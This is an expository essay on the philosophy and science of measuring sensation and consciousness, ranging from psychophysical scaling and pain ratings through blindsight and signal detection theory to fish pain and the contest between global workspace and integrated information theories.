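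An ordering can support more than the first row if people order the differences between sensations as well as the sensations themselves. If they can say which of two differences is bigger, and their answers pass Michell's test and several others, researchers can't space the numbers however they like, because most spacings would put some of the differences in the wrong order. With enough comparisons, researchers can construct an interval scale without anyone adding one sensation to another. James's remark about pink and scarlet doesn't count against such a scale, since he agreed that we compare distances.

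Real judgments are less consistent than a ranking requires. You may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still easily tell A from C. The mathematician Norbert Wiener showed in 1921 how to construct a scale from such judgments. He also complained about the "mathematical stupidity" of treating a just noticeable difference as infinitely small.

In 2000 Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested whether people who adjust a sound to be "twice as loud" are using the number 2. If people make a tone twice as loud and then make the result three times as loud, they should reach the same sound level as when they do the tripling first, and in the data they did. They should also reach that level by making the original tone six times as loud in one step, but they did not.

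So listeners seem able to change loudness by consistent proportions, but the proportion they call "twice" needn't be 2. This is a reason not to take Stevens's numbers at face value, though it supports the idea that loudness has some quantitative structure.

Sounds even allow something like addition, because an experimenter can play one tone to each ear. Steingrimsson found that swapping the two tones between the ears nearly always changes how loud the pair sounds, whereas swapping two weights on a scale doesn't change their total. Luce and Suppes describe how to account for this by counting one ear more than the other.

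### One set of reports, two sets of feelings

A harder problem would remain even with better data of the same kind. A light causes a sensation, and the sensation leads to a report. Experimenters can measure the light and record the report, but they don't observe the sensation. They are trying to work out two functions, one from the light to the sensation and one from the sensation to the report, using only the combined result.

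Suppose people's ratings of brightness fit R = I^0.5 exactly. Perhaps the sensation also grows as I^0.5 and people report it faithfully. Or perhaps Fechner was right that the sensation grows as the logarithm of the light, but people stretch the upper end of the scale when they turn sensations into numbers:

| Light (I) | Report (R) | Sensation if S = I^0.5 and R = S | Sensation if S = ln I and R = e^(S/2) |
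|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 4.16 |

Both accounts fit every report perfectly. In the first, going from 16 to 64 adds four times as much sensation as going from 1 to 4, while in the second it adds the same amount. Infinitely many other accounts fit just as well, because we can stretch or squeeze the sensations in any way that keeps their order, then adjust the reporting function to cancel out the change.

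More sophisticated theories have the same problem. In 1972 David Krantz derived Stevens's power law from simple assumptions about how people judge ratios and match one sense with another, but the result contained an unknown increasing function. Krantz removed it by assuming that people judge length accurately. Luce and Suppes say there was no strong rationale for this assumption.

It might help to ask people for matches instead of numbers. People can turn up a light until it seems as strong as a given tone, and Stevens's law implies that the light's intensity, J, will be a power function of the tone's intensity, I. But Fechner's law implies the same, so finding a power function would not show which law is right. If k1 log I = k2 log J, then J is a power function of I with the exponent k1/k2.

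People can also adjust a light until it looks halfway between two others, which seems to offer a test of how sensation grows with intensity. For lights of intensity 1 and 64, the halfway point should be 8 if sensation is logarithmic, and about 20 if it grows as the square root of intensity. In the nineteenth century Joseph Delboeuf got logarithmic results over part of the range, but later experimenters found that contrast between the lights strongly affected such experiments. Julius Merkel then found halfway points that fit neither a logarithm nor simple proportion.

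Even a clean result of 8 wouldn't be decisive. Someone who believes that S = I^0.5 could say that people find the halfway point by comparing ratios. The three sensations would then be 1, about 2.8 and 8, and the second and third would each be about 2.8 times the one before.

Stevens hoped to find the answer in the nerves, because he thought that their firing rate follows a power law too. Ross is pessimistic, because the rate depends on where in the nervous system one measures it and on what the person has been exposed to. Some sensory systems also respond to a stronger stimulus by recruiting more neurons instead of making each one fire faster. Researchers would also need to know which stage of this activity determines how strong the sensation is.

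The problem has limits, though, because 64 still stands for a brighter light than 16 however we stretch the numbers. There is also evidence that reports of loudness reflect more than the physical sound. In 1995 Zwislocki and Hertig reviewed experiments on people who had normal hearing in one ear and a hearing loss, or a masking noise, in the other. A sound had to be physically stronger in the worse ear to seem equally loud. When the loudness matched, people noticed small changes about equally well in either ear, even though the physical levels differed.

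So a sound's perceived loudness was a better predictor of what people could notice than its physical level was. This is a good reason to think that loudness is a real feature of hearing with effects of its own. But it doesn't show whether one step in loudness is as big as another, and von Kries may have been partly right about that. If two ways of spacing the sensations fit every judgment people could make, we may have to pick the one that gives simpler laws.

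### What does 6 out of 10 mean?

The same reasoning applies to pain. In the laser experiment by Franz and colleagues, the uninjured people's mean ratings were roughly three times as high as those of the people with spinal cord injuries. This doesn't mean the uninjured people felt three times as much pain, because nobody has shown that a rating twice as high on a scale from zero to 100 means twice as much pain.

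A fall in one patient's rating from 8 to 4 after a painkiller is good evidence that the pain has eased, but it isn't evidence that the pain has halved. Even the first conclusion assumes that the patient uses the scale the same way both times. A patient who passes a kidney stone between two appointments may change their idea of what counts as a 10.

Averages need more care than individual ratings because they depend on the spacing between ratings. Suppose two patients on drug A rate their pain 1 and 9, while two on drug B both rate it 6. The average is 5 for drug A and 6 for drug B, so drug A seems better. But if the pain actually grows as the square of the rating, the average is 41 for drug A and 36 for drug B, and drug B is better. If every patient on one drug gave a lower rating than every patient on the other, no change in spacing could reverse the result. Clinical results are rarely that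 clear, but we should worry much less about a large, consistent difference than about a small difference between averages.

Comparing two people's sensations is harder still. Fechner thought that one person's sensation really differs from another's, but that neither person can perceive the difference because nobody has both sensations to compare. He suggested thinking of this as an infinitely large threshold for noticing a difference.

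Suppose Ann rates a burn 7 and Ben rates a similar burn 4. Ann may be in more pain, or Ben may be saving the higher numbers for something worse. When one person rates different burns, we can at least hope that their reporting function, which turns the feeling into a number, stays the same. Two people may differ both in that function and in how much a similar burn hurts them.

We could ask Ann and Ben to match their pain to the loudness of a tone, which would remove differences in how they use numbers, but this would help only if the tone sounded equally loud to both of them. We could also count how many just noticeable steps each person's pain is above zero, but this would help only if a step is as big for Ann as for Ben. The experiments on people with one bad ear make the second idea a bit less arbitrary, since equal loudness went with an equal ability to notice changes. But those experiments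 compared two ears in the same person, which is very different from comparing two people.

All of these methods depend on an assumption about how Ann and Ben are alike. Some such assumptions are reasonable, particularly if their nervous systems are similar, and we rely on them whenever we decide whose injury to treat first. Ann can't entirely avoid assumptions even when she compares her own pain today with her pain last week, since she has to trust her memory.

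### Could your red be my green?

Pain can be stronger or weaker, but it is less clear what it would mean to measure the way red looks. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) argues that numbers can't do this. If a number only names something, like a code on a paint chart, any other number would work just as well. For a number to measure something, the arithmetic has to mean something, such as "twice as long" or "midway between". But arithmetic expresses only relations, so numbers can only name red in itself.

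John Locke imagined in the seventeenth century that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum. In the usual modern version, red things look to you the way green things look to me, and vice versa. We both learned to call tomatoes red and stop at the same traffic lights, so we would never discover the difference by naming colors.

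We might be able to measure the quality of experiences by comparing them with one another. Researchers show people pairs of colors and ask how similar each pair looks. A computer then draws a map that places colors farther apart the more different they look. Philosophers and psychologists call such a map a quality space. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe the hypothesis that relations like these are part of what an experience is like. A program can align two people's maps without using color names, by rotating one until it fits the other as well as possible. The researchers then check whether red on one map lines up with red on the other.

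Such a test could reveal some swaps. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If lemons looked to you the way a deep blue looks to me, and black and white looked the same to both of us, you would say that a lemon looks more like black paper than white paper, which nobody with ordinary color vision says.

The test works because yellow and blue have different relations to other colors, but it can fail when a map is symmetrical. Five grays evenly spaced from black to white form such a map, because the first is as far from the second as the fifth is from the fourth, and so on for every other pair. If black looked to you the way white looks to me, and the grays between were also reversed, we would give the same similarity ratings. We could look for other relations that break the symmetry, such as white's dazzling effect in bright sunlight, but a skeptic will imagine that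 these are reversed too.

*Enriched category as a model of qualia structure based on similarity judgements* (Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo, 2022) makes a mathematical case for maps. It uses category theory, which describes objects through their relations to one another. Roughly, by the Yoneda lemma, an object's relations to all the others determine everything the theory can express about it. The paper proposes that a quale, such as the look of red, can likewise be characterized by its relations to all other qualia.

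This works well within one person's map, where black and white have different relations because only black is next to dark gray. But your grays can still be matched to mine in two equally good ways, and the lemma doesn't determine which is right. It also can't prove that an experience is nothing more than its relations, so Tsuchiya and colleagues have to assume that or leave it open.

The maps also depend on ratings, so they have the same problem as pain scales. If people rate differences from 0 to 7, a 6 may not mean twice as much difference as a 3. One response is to use only the order of the ratings. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) takes this approach to relative similarity. It starts from an experience of three color chips, in which one chip looks less similar to a reference chip than the other does. If people compare enough pairs, the order alone largely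 determines where each color goes on the map.

A map may also be the wrong way to represent experiences. On a map, red is as far from orange as orange is from red, but people might rate the pair differently depending on which color they see first. Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025) propose looking for such order effects, which would suggest that experiences aren't fixed points with fixed distances between them.

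Within these limits, similarity ratings are useful. They don't require color words, and Moriguchi and colleagues used them to compare young children with adults in a 2025 study listed in Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's Relational Approach to Consciousness*. In *Qualia structures collapse for geometric shapes, but not faces* (2025), people rated the similarity of faces, letters and disks, either with full attention or with their attention mostly elsewhere. Maps of the ratings for faces still aligned well when people paid little attention, but those for letters and disks did not.

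Unattended letters may look less distinct than unattended faces. Or the letters may have looked just as distinct, but people who were busy with something else may have been worse at remembering or comparing them. As with brightness, the experimenters must infer the experience from the ratings. The results for faces still make the second explanation a little harder to defend, because anyone who offers it must explain why being busy didn't also impair the comparison of faces.

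### The beetle in the box

Suppose your map matches mine perfectly and we use every color word in the same way. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt that there is still a question about whether red looks the same to both of us, even though there seems to be one.

Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. People might have quite different things in their boxes, the things might keep changing, or some boxes might be empty. If people can still use the word "beetle" in the same way, then the word isn't a name for whatever is in the box.

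Wittgenstein argued against the idea that "pain" gets its meaning when each of us privately attaches the word to an inner object. His argument seems to apply to "red" as well. If we can talk about red things equally well however they look to each of us, then a difference in how they look that no map or conversation could reveal would play no part in what we say. It is then not obvious what we are asking when we ask whether red looks the same to everyone.

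One reply is that this argument is only about words. Even if "beetle" doesn't name the thing in my box, I may have something in there, and it may be different from yours.

Another objection is that pain isn't much like the beetle. The beetle makes no difference to what anyone does, whereas it seems that people swear and run for the tap because a burn hurts. If that is right, we can learn something about a feeling from its effects on behaviour. The beetle argument is much stronger against the qualia that Jackson believed in when he wrote about Mary in 1982, which he thought had no effect on what anyone said.

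We can also imagine a swap within one life. You wake up tomorrow and grass looks the way tomatoes used to look. You would notice and tell people, and they would understand you. If it makes sense to say that your colors have changed since yesterday, it seems it should also make sense to say that they differ from mine. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that we understand the first case because you remember how things looked and can say so, but that no such memory or report connects the experiences of two different people.

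Physicalists don't have to choose between these replies. If experiences are physical, red can look different to the two of us only if there is a physical difference between us. That difference might not show up in anything we say or do, but neuroscientists could look for it. It would be hard to find, because they would have to know which of the many differences between two brains affect how colors look.

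Like zombies, a swap that made no physical difference at all would be possible only if physicalism were false. So anyone who argues that feeling can't be physical because no measurement could detect such a swap has assumed the conclusion.

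## How can anyone tell whether something is felt at all?

Researchers who use pain ratings and color maps assume that the people who supply them feel something, but sometimes that is what we want to find out. A patient with brain damage may say they see nothing and still point to the right place. A fish on a hook thrashes, but it can't tell us whether it feels pain.

No instrument detects feeling directly. Experimenters record button presses, pupil changes or brain scans, and they need what Michel calls a detection rule to infer from these whether someone feels something. The usual rule is that people can report what they are conscious of. Another is that people who are confident they perceived something perceived it consciously. Michel counts a rule as reliable if procedures that use it usually determine correctly whether someone is conscious of something.

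Some rules are better than others. Hardly anyone would conclude that a person saw a light just because their pupil shrank. But to show that the rule about reports is reliable, we would have to collect cases in which people have visual sensations and count how often they report them. To find those cases without asking anyone, we would need a second rule, perhaps that people who act sensibly on a visual cue must have seen it. Anyone who doubts the first rule can doubt the second too, and we would need a third to check it.

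Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, accepts that experimenters can check a person's reports against one another for consistency, but not against the experience itself. Gamez therefore wants them to state openly that they assume reports vary with consciousness and that everything conscious during the experiment can be reported. Their findings are then true given those assumptions. Stating the assumptions is honest, but the second one rules out some of the possibilities people most want to investigate, such as experiences in the brain that the person has no way to report.

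### Seeing less or saying less?

Reports can also mislead because people differ in how sure they want to be before they say they saw something. Suppose Ann and Ben each watch a screen where a faint flash appears on half the trials, and after every trial they say whether there was one.

| | "Yes" when there was a flash (hits) | "Yes" when there wasn't (false alarms) | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
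|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which assumes that the visual system is noisy, so every trial gives it some evidence for a flash, even when the screen stays blank. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve across trials, and a flash shifts the whole curve upward. A person says "yes" when the evidence on a trial passes a threshold called the criterion.

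Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. For Ann, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, so d' is about 1. For Ben, z(0.31) is about −0.5 and z(0.07) is about −1.48, so d' is again about 1. The criterion is

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

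A person with a criterion of zero favors neither answer, and a person with a higher one needs more evidence to say "yes". Ben's answers separate flashes from blanks as well as Ann's do, but he says "yes" to fewer than a third of the flashes and she says it to more than two thirds.

The table would be the same whether Ben sees fewer flashes than Ann or only reports fewer. He may have the same faint impressions as she does but be more cautious about saying "yes". If so, a small payment for every hit might get him to say "yes" more often without changing how anything looks to him. Or perhaps weak evidence gives Ann an impression of a flash but gives Ben no experience at all.

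Experimenters can remove most of the effect of caution with a forced choice. They show a flash in one of two intervals and make the person pick which one. Ann and Ben only have to compare two amounts of evidence, so they should do equally well, at about 76 percent correct. This is a fair test of sensitivity, but people sometimes pick correctly and insist that they were guessing.

People sometimes deny seeing a thing but can still tell what it was. In 1898 the psychologist Boris Sidis took such cases as evidence of a second, "subwaking" self. Later psychologists had a simpler explanation, that people consciously saw the stimulus just well enough to guess, but not well enough to say they had seen it. Someone who denies seeing a thing may therefore have perceived it unconsciously, or may have seen it faintly and set a high standard for saying so. Phillips and Block discuss this "problem of the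 criterion" in a published debate.

Researchers know that the second possibility is hard to exclude. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, surveyed experts and found that 94 percent believed subliminal processing exists, but only 36 percent thought anyone had unequivocally demonstrated it.

Peters and Lau then tried a test that caution couldn't distort. People judged the tilt of a pattern in each of two intervals, although only one contained a pattern, and another image masked that pattern. They then chose which judgment they trusted more. If people could perceive the tilt unconsciously, they should have judged it better than chance without knowing which judgment to trust. Instead, their choices were about as good as an ideal observer could have made from the same evidence. Peters and Lau concluded that people who do better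 than chance on such a task probably have some experience of the pattern.

That conclusion also depends on a rule for detecting experience, namely that confidence is a sign of it. *Deflating inflation* criticizes Ko and Lau for relying on the same rule in earlier work on blindsight without arguing for it.

Many experimenters combine rules to be safe. *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions* describes an experiment with hidden words that kept only the trials on which people reported no experience of the word. It also checked that they couldn't identify the words in a forced choice, where they were right 50.2 percent of the time. Few people would object to the result when both rules agree, but the rules conflict in blindsight, where people report seeing nothing yet do better than chance in a forced choice.

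### What does a blindsight patient see?

A man known to researchers as GY lost almost all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and in clinical tests he denies seeing lights there. But when experimenters make him choose which way something moved on that side, he can be right almost every time.

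Most researchers think GY does this without any visual experience. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that GY does have visual experiences on his right, but that they are so poor and unlike ordinary vision that he doesn't call them seeing. GY would then be a more extreme version of the cautious Ben.

Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, measured how cautious the blindsight patient GY was in reporting targets. His criterion was about 2 when he had to say whether there was a target, and about zero when he was forced to choose which of two intervals contained it. Someone with a criterion of 2 and a sensitivity (d') of 2 would report only about 16 percent of targets, but would pick the right interval about 92 percent of the time. So a big gap between what a patient reports and how well he does in a forced choice does not by itself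 show that his vision is unconscious.

For moving targets, GY's sensitivity in one task was related to his sensitivity in the other as Phillips would expect. For stationary ones, he was more sensitive in the forced choice, which caution alone can't explain. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two macaques with damage on one side of the visual cortex, but not when they showed faint targets on the animals' unaffected side. Phillips's answer is one Azzopardi and Cowey suggested themselves. If GY's criterion varies from trial to trial, his yes-or-no answers will be erratic and he will look less sensitive than he is, a problem a forced choice wouldn't have.

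Results also depend on the question experimenters ask. *The nature of blindsight*, a review, notes that some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual blindsight findings with a patient called GR, then concluded from a third experiment that GR's vision was badly degraded but conscious.

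Such reports of awareness don't always help Phillips. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient called SL on features such as color, orientation and motion. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, point out that SL reported awareness on more than half the trials but performed at chance on four of the five tasks. Perhaps SL was aware that something had appeared but not of what it looked like. An experience like that couldn't explain how other patients tell one shape or direction from another.

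Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from an experiment that showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he would be equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. A generally cautious temperament can't explain this difference, because the same man was answering on both sides.

Phillips replies that two very different experiences can lead to equally good answers. A color-blind driver can tell from the lamp's position that a traffic light means stop. If GY's experiences on the blind side are strange enough, he might reasonably apply a stricter standard to them. Michel and Lau find this hard to reconcile with how he bet on his answers. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so he knew he did well there, but his bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right. They think that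 if he had experiences to go on, years of practice should have taught him to use them.

In another experiment, GY had to say where a striped patch was *not*. At high contrast on his blind side, he wrongly chose its actual location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he had to say where it was (64 percent). The experimenters took this to show that he lacked conscious information about the patch. Phillips suggests that GY followed a natural strategy of answering as usual and switching only if he saw the patch. Since he hardly ever says he sees anything on that side, he would hardly ever switch. Phillips also asks why unconscious information that can guide a slow, deliberate choice couldn't guide the opposite choice just as well.

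Michel and Lau suggest more generally that there may be two criteria, one for saying "yes" and an earlier one for having any experience at all. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, but we don't have faint elephant experiences all day. Some activity presumably falls below the level needed for any experience, however we decide to answer questions. In some illusions, sounds also make people see extra flashes, and these appear in the statistics as a change of criterion even though the flashes look real. So Ben's high criterion might reflect what he sees.

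This is a good reason not to define seeing as sensitivity. If we did, no experiment could show that two people with the same d' differed in what they saw. It doesn't follow that GY's high criterion is perceptual. Still, Phillips's account requires GY's experiences to be informative enough to guide accurate choices, yet so odd that GY reports awareness only 3 percent of the time. That is possible, but there is little independent evidence for it.

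### Do we experience more than we can report?

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed twelve letters at people for a twentieth of a second, in three rows of four. They said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone just after the flash signalled which row to name, and they could name about three letters from any row. They didn't know the row in advance, so they must still have had information about roughly nine letters when they heard the tone. When Sperling delayed the tone by a second, it helped very little.

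Block's *Consciousness, Big Science, and Conceptual Clarity* describes a later version from Victor Lamme's laboratory. People see a circle of eight rectangles for half a second, then a gray screen, then another circle. A line marks one position, and they say whether the rectangle there has changed orientation. If the line appears with the second circle, they can do this for about four of the eight rectangles. If it appears during the gray screen, up to a second and a half after the first circle disappears, they can do it for almost seven.

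Block and Lamme conclude that people consciously experience all the rectangles but can think about and report only about half of them, so experience "overflows" access. They don't claim that any rectangle is completely inaccessible, since the line could have marked any one of them.

The results show that people's brains hold more information than they can report at once, but not that all of it is conscious. Perhaps people keep the details unconsciously until the line draws their attention to one rectangle. Sid Kouider and colleagues have suggested that people are aware of some features of each item and not others, so they might see that there are twelve letters without seeing which letters they are. People do say they saw all the letters, but that report is much vaguer than naming a letter.

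Michel found almost the same argument in the nineteenth century. George Henry Lewes claimed in 1879 that if you turn your attention to your toes and feel them, the sensation must have been there already, because attention couldn't create it. Harald Höffding answered that attention can bring an unconscious impression into consciousness. According to Michel, Phillips reviewed the current methods for settling the dispute and concluded that "we do not know how to find out".

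Brain scans don't obviously help. Some patients with damage to one side of the brain can identify a single object on their left or right, but when shown one on each side, they deny seeing one of them. Geraint Rees scanned one such patient, known as GK. When GK said he hadn't seen a face on his left, the area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he said he had.

We might try to find out whether GK experienced the face without knowing it by scanning people who certainly see a face and checking whether GK has the same brain activity. But people who report a face also have activity in frontal and parietal areas that goes with being able to think and talk about it. GK didn't experience the face if that activity is part of the experience, but he may have if it only makes the experience available for report. Block points out that the scan was meant to tell us which of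 these is true.

### Can experiments do without reports?

Experimenters can separate seeing from reporting by not asking people to report. In binocular rivalry, each eye looks at a different picture, and what the person sees switches between the two every few seconds. People usually press a button at each switch, so the brain activity recorded at that moment includes the activity involved in deciding and pressing.

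In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues tracked switches in what people saw without relying on their reports. They used patterns that moved in different directions and recorded eye movements, because the eyes tend to follow whichever pattern the person currently sees. Frontal areas of the brain responded to the switches when people pressed buttons to report them, but not when they only watched. Activity in the visual and parietal areas continued in both cases. This suggests that at least some of the frontal activity had more to do with reporting the switches than with seeing them.

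Such "no-report" methods still need a detection rule. We trust eye movements as a sign of what people see because they match what people say they see when asked. The methods also remove only the report. Someone who watches quietly may still notice each switch and think "there it goes again", and Block has objected that this leaves in place much of the activity that goes with access.

Christof Koch and Nao Tsuchiya have proposed an experiment on genetically modified mice. A light would shut off the signals that the frontal areas of a mouse's brain send back to its sensory areas, and the experimenters would test whether the mouse could still consciously see a single object. Since a mouse can't report what it sees, it would in effect bet food on its own choices, and a high bet would count as a sign of conscious perception.

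Block doubts that the bets would settle much. Without those signals, the mouse's experience might be so chaotic that it wouldn't bet on anything, even things it saw. High bets could also mislead, since one man with blindsight across his whole visual field walked down a cluttered hallway with apparent confidence.

### Does a fish feel pain?

Fish try to avoid things that could injure them, and they react less to injury after a painkiller. Fish injected with a harmful chemical will even leave an interesting tank for a bare one if the bare tank has a painkiller in its water. Many people would conclude that these fish are in pain. Others answer that fish have no cortex and that feeling requires one. Michel uses the dispute as an example of people rejecting each other's rules for detecting feeling.

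Behavior that looks purposeful isn't always convincing evidence of feeling. If you put acid on the thigh of a decapitated frog, it will try to wipe the acid off with the foot on that side. If you then cut off that foot and reapply the acid, the frog fails to reach the spot with the stump, seems to hesitate for a few moments, and then tries the other foot. The physiologist Alexandre Herzen thought that if we infer pain from such behavior in a whole frog, it is irrational not to infer it in a headless one. But most physiologists came to believe that the spinal cord works automatically. A fish that changes tanks to get a painkiller is doing something more complicated, but we need a reason to think the extra complication requires feeling.

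Researchers often look to experiments on people for a reason to think an animal is conscious. If a tone comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone. When there is a pause between the tone and the puff, they seem to learn only if they are conscious of the tone. So perhaps an animal that can learn across the pause is conscious too.

Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, find two gaps in this reasoning. The first is the indicator validity problem. Doctors check a medical test by trying it on people with and without the disease. To check a test for consciousness in the same way, we would need some creatures that we already knew were not conscious at all, and we have no agreed way to identify them. Researchers instead compare conscious and unconscious processing in people who are conscious throughout.

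One way to look for consciousness in other creatures is to test them on tasks that people can't do unconsciously. Browning and Veit compare this to looking for signs of life by studying living and dead animals. Dead animals decompose and living ones don't, but a rock doesn't decompose either, and it isn't alive. Similarly, a creature without consciousness might do those tasks easily. And a task that people can do unconsciously might still be a sign of consciousness. People sometimes drive home without being aware of it, but perhaps only a creature that had once learned to drive consciously could do that.

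The second gap, the extrapolation problem, is that even a perfect test for people might not work on anything else. We can justify using it on other animals by pointing to common ancestors and similar nervous systems, although this support is weaker the more distantly an animal is related to us. Machines have no such ancestry or anatomy, so Browning and Veit think no current test developed on people can justify a conclusion about whether a machine feels anything.

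Michel concluded that we should stay agnostic about fish. Browning and Veit are more hopeful, and suggest combining several kinds of evidence, such as learning to link events separated by a pause, avoiding harm and having complex enough neural circuits. If tests that rest on different assumptions agree, consciousness may be the best explanation of the results. But as they admit, almost all the current tests assume that unconscious processing in people is a good guide to creatures without consciousness. If that assumption is wrong, the tests could all be wrong for the same reason. Since we have to decide how to treat fish before anyone settles this, Browning and Veit recommend erring on the side of protecting animals that may be conscious.

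### How people made thermometers without knowing the temperature

People once had to judge temperature by touch, which is not very reliable. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. Nobody could check the first thermometers against the true temperature, because nobody had another way to find out what it was. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls the way out "epistemic iteration". It went roughly like this:

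1. People noticed that the hotter something felt, the more it usually made a fluid in a tube expand.
2. The best explanation was that a single quantity, temperature, caused both the sensation and the expansion.
3. They could then use the fluid where touch was no help, for example to compare pots of boiling water.
4. When touch and the instrument disagreed, and there was no sign that the instrument was faulty, they trusted the instrument.

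They first trusted the fluid because it mostly agreed with touch, then used it to correct touch. Later scientists compared instruments with one another. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers, even though he had no independent way to check the true temperature.

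So we may still be able to measure feeling even though we have no independent check on our detection rules. McKilliam describes similar proposals for studying consciousness from several philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, Tim Bayne, Jonathan Birch and Michel. Michel starts from the principles that people are more likely to be conscious of something if they can respond to it meaningfully, and that they can usually tell whether they are conscious of it. We can treat both principles as fallible guesses and use each to correct the other.

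The natural-kind method applies this to a whole group of abilities. Researchers start with clear cases, in which people say they saw something and nobody doubts them, and look for abilities that people have in those cases but lack when they report seeing nothing. For example, people can override a response that an earlier stimulus has primed, and quickly notice when a learned pattern no longer holds. A simple explanation is that the brain has a distinct way of processing information that makes these abilities possible and also feels like something.

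Suppose fish had the same abilities, and lost them together when experimenters masked a stimulus, just as people do. McKilliam thinks this would be compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that gives rise to experience in us. Browning and Veit could still say that a fish might do all this without feeling anything, but they would then need another explanation of why the same abilities come and go together in fish and people. Such a pattern seems much better evidence than a single test.

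The method can also correct what people say about themselves. When people who report mental images imagine something, it affects their pupil size and which picture they see first in binocular rivalry. Scary stories also frighten them more than they frighten people who report none, although scary pictures affect both groups equally. If someone claimed to have vivid mental images but showed none of these effects, we might reasonably start to doubt the claim.

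### Is there one thing to find?

Thermometers succeeded partly because how hot things feel and how much fluids expand both depended on one quantity, temperature. McKilliam doubts that consciousness will be so simple. The brain makes information widely available, monitors its own states and processes what the senses take in. Each of these may have its own group of abilities, which partly overlaps with the others. If so, researchers could carefully follow the same method and still identify different things, depending on where they started.

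McKilliam explains this with an analogy from Chang. Newton's method finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly improving a guess. For the curve x² − 1, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 1.25, then 1.025, and soon settles at 1. A first guess of −0.5 leads to −1.25, then −1.025, and settles at −1. More steps will never bring the two sequences together.

In the disagreement over blindsight, researchers who give more weight to what patients say may end up identifying consciousness with self-monitoring or with information that is widely available in the brain, while those who give more weight to forced choices may end up identifying it with sensory processing. Phillips raised this problem about starting points in 2018. McKilliam thinks researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting from people's own judgments, but calls this speculative.

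Knowing exactly which abilities go together would still be progress. Doctors could test a patient who can't speak for each group of abilities, and biologists could test a fish the same way. But if GY turned out to have one group on his right side and not the other, we would still have to decide which group goes with feeling before we could say whether he sees anything there.

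## What have direct tests of rival theories decided?

With a well-supported theory of consciousness, we could say whether GY sees anything on his right. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) puts the number of theories at about two dozen and argues that their supporters don't even agree on what needs explaining. For a long time researchers mostly tested these theories one at a time. In the largest attempt so far to test two of them against each other, some of each theory's predictions failed.

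### Broadcasting and integration

The two theories were global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT).

GNWT, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed, starts from the fact that the brain does a lot unconsciously, such as perceiving a face, parsing a sentence and keeping one's posture (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Local circuits do this work in parallel. If the activity in one of them is strong enough, it sets off an "ignition", a sudden burst of activity in a network of long-range neurons that connect the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with areas farther back. The network broadcasts the information widely, so that the person can talk about it, remember it and plan with it. Supporters of GNWT think that we experience this broadcasting as being conscious of something.

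Ignition comes about a quarter of a second after a picture appears, according to Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Activity in the network can then subside until it ignites again to broadcast something new. You can go on seeing the picture in the meantime.

Giulio Tononi, who devised IIT, starts from experience instead. He lists five properties that he thinks every experience has: it exists for the person who has it, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified, and it has definite limits. He then asks what a physical system would need to be like to have the same properties. For a system to be unified, for example, its parts must affect one another so much that it can't be treated as several separate systems. Phi measures how unified a system is in this sense.

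Suppose two units, each on or off, swap states at every tick of a clock. If you know both current states, you know exactly what both will be next. If you then cut the connections and feed each unit random input, each is equally likely to be on or off next, so the cut has destroyed two bits of information about the pair's next state. If each unit had only copied its own state, the cut would have destroyed no information, and phi would be zero.

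The full definition of phi uses the cut that does the least damage, and phi has to be calculated for every set of units that might be conscious. According to IIT, the set with the highest phi is the conscious one, and the pattern of causes and effects within it is identical to the experience. There are about 10^90 ways to divide just 300 neurons into two groups, so nobody can calculate phi for a human brain. Tononi and his colleagues instead make an educated guess that phi is highest toward the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like networks.

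Other theories make similar claims about the brain. According to higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's, a state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it, and some supporters think the prefrontal cortex does this. According to recurrent processing theory, we become conscious of what we see when visual areas send signals back and forth among themselves.

### Can the method choose the theory?

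GNWT and IIT each had plenty of supporting evidence before anyone compared them directly. In 2022, Yaron and colleagues reviewed 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. They found that a study's methods predicted which theory it would support, regardless of its results (Mudrik, 2025).
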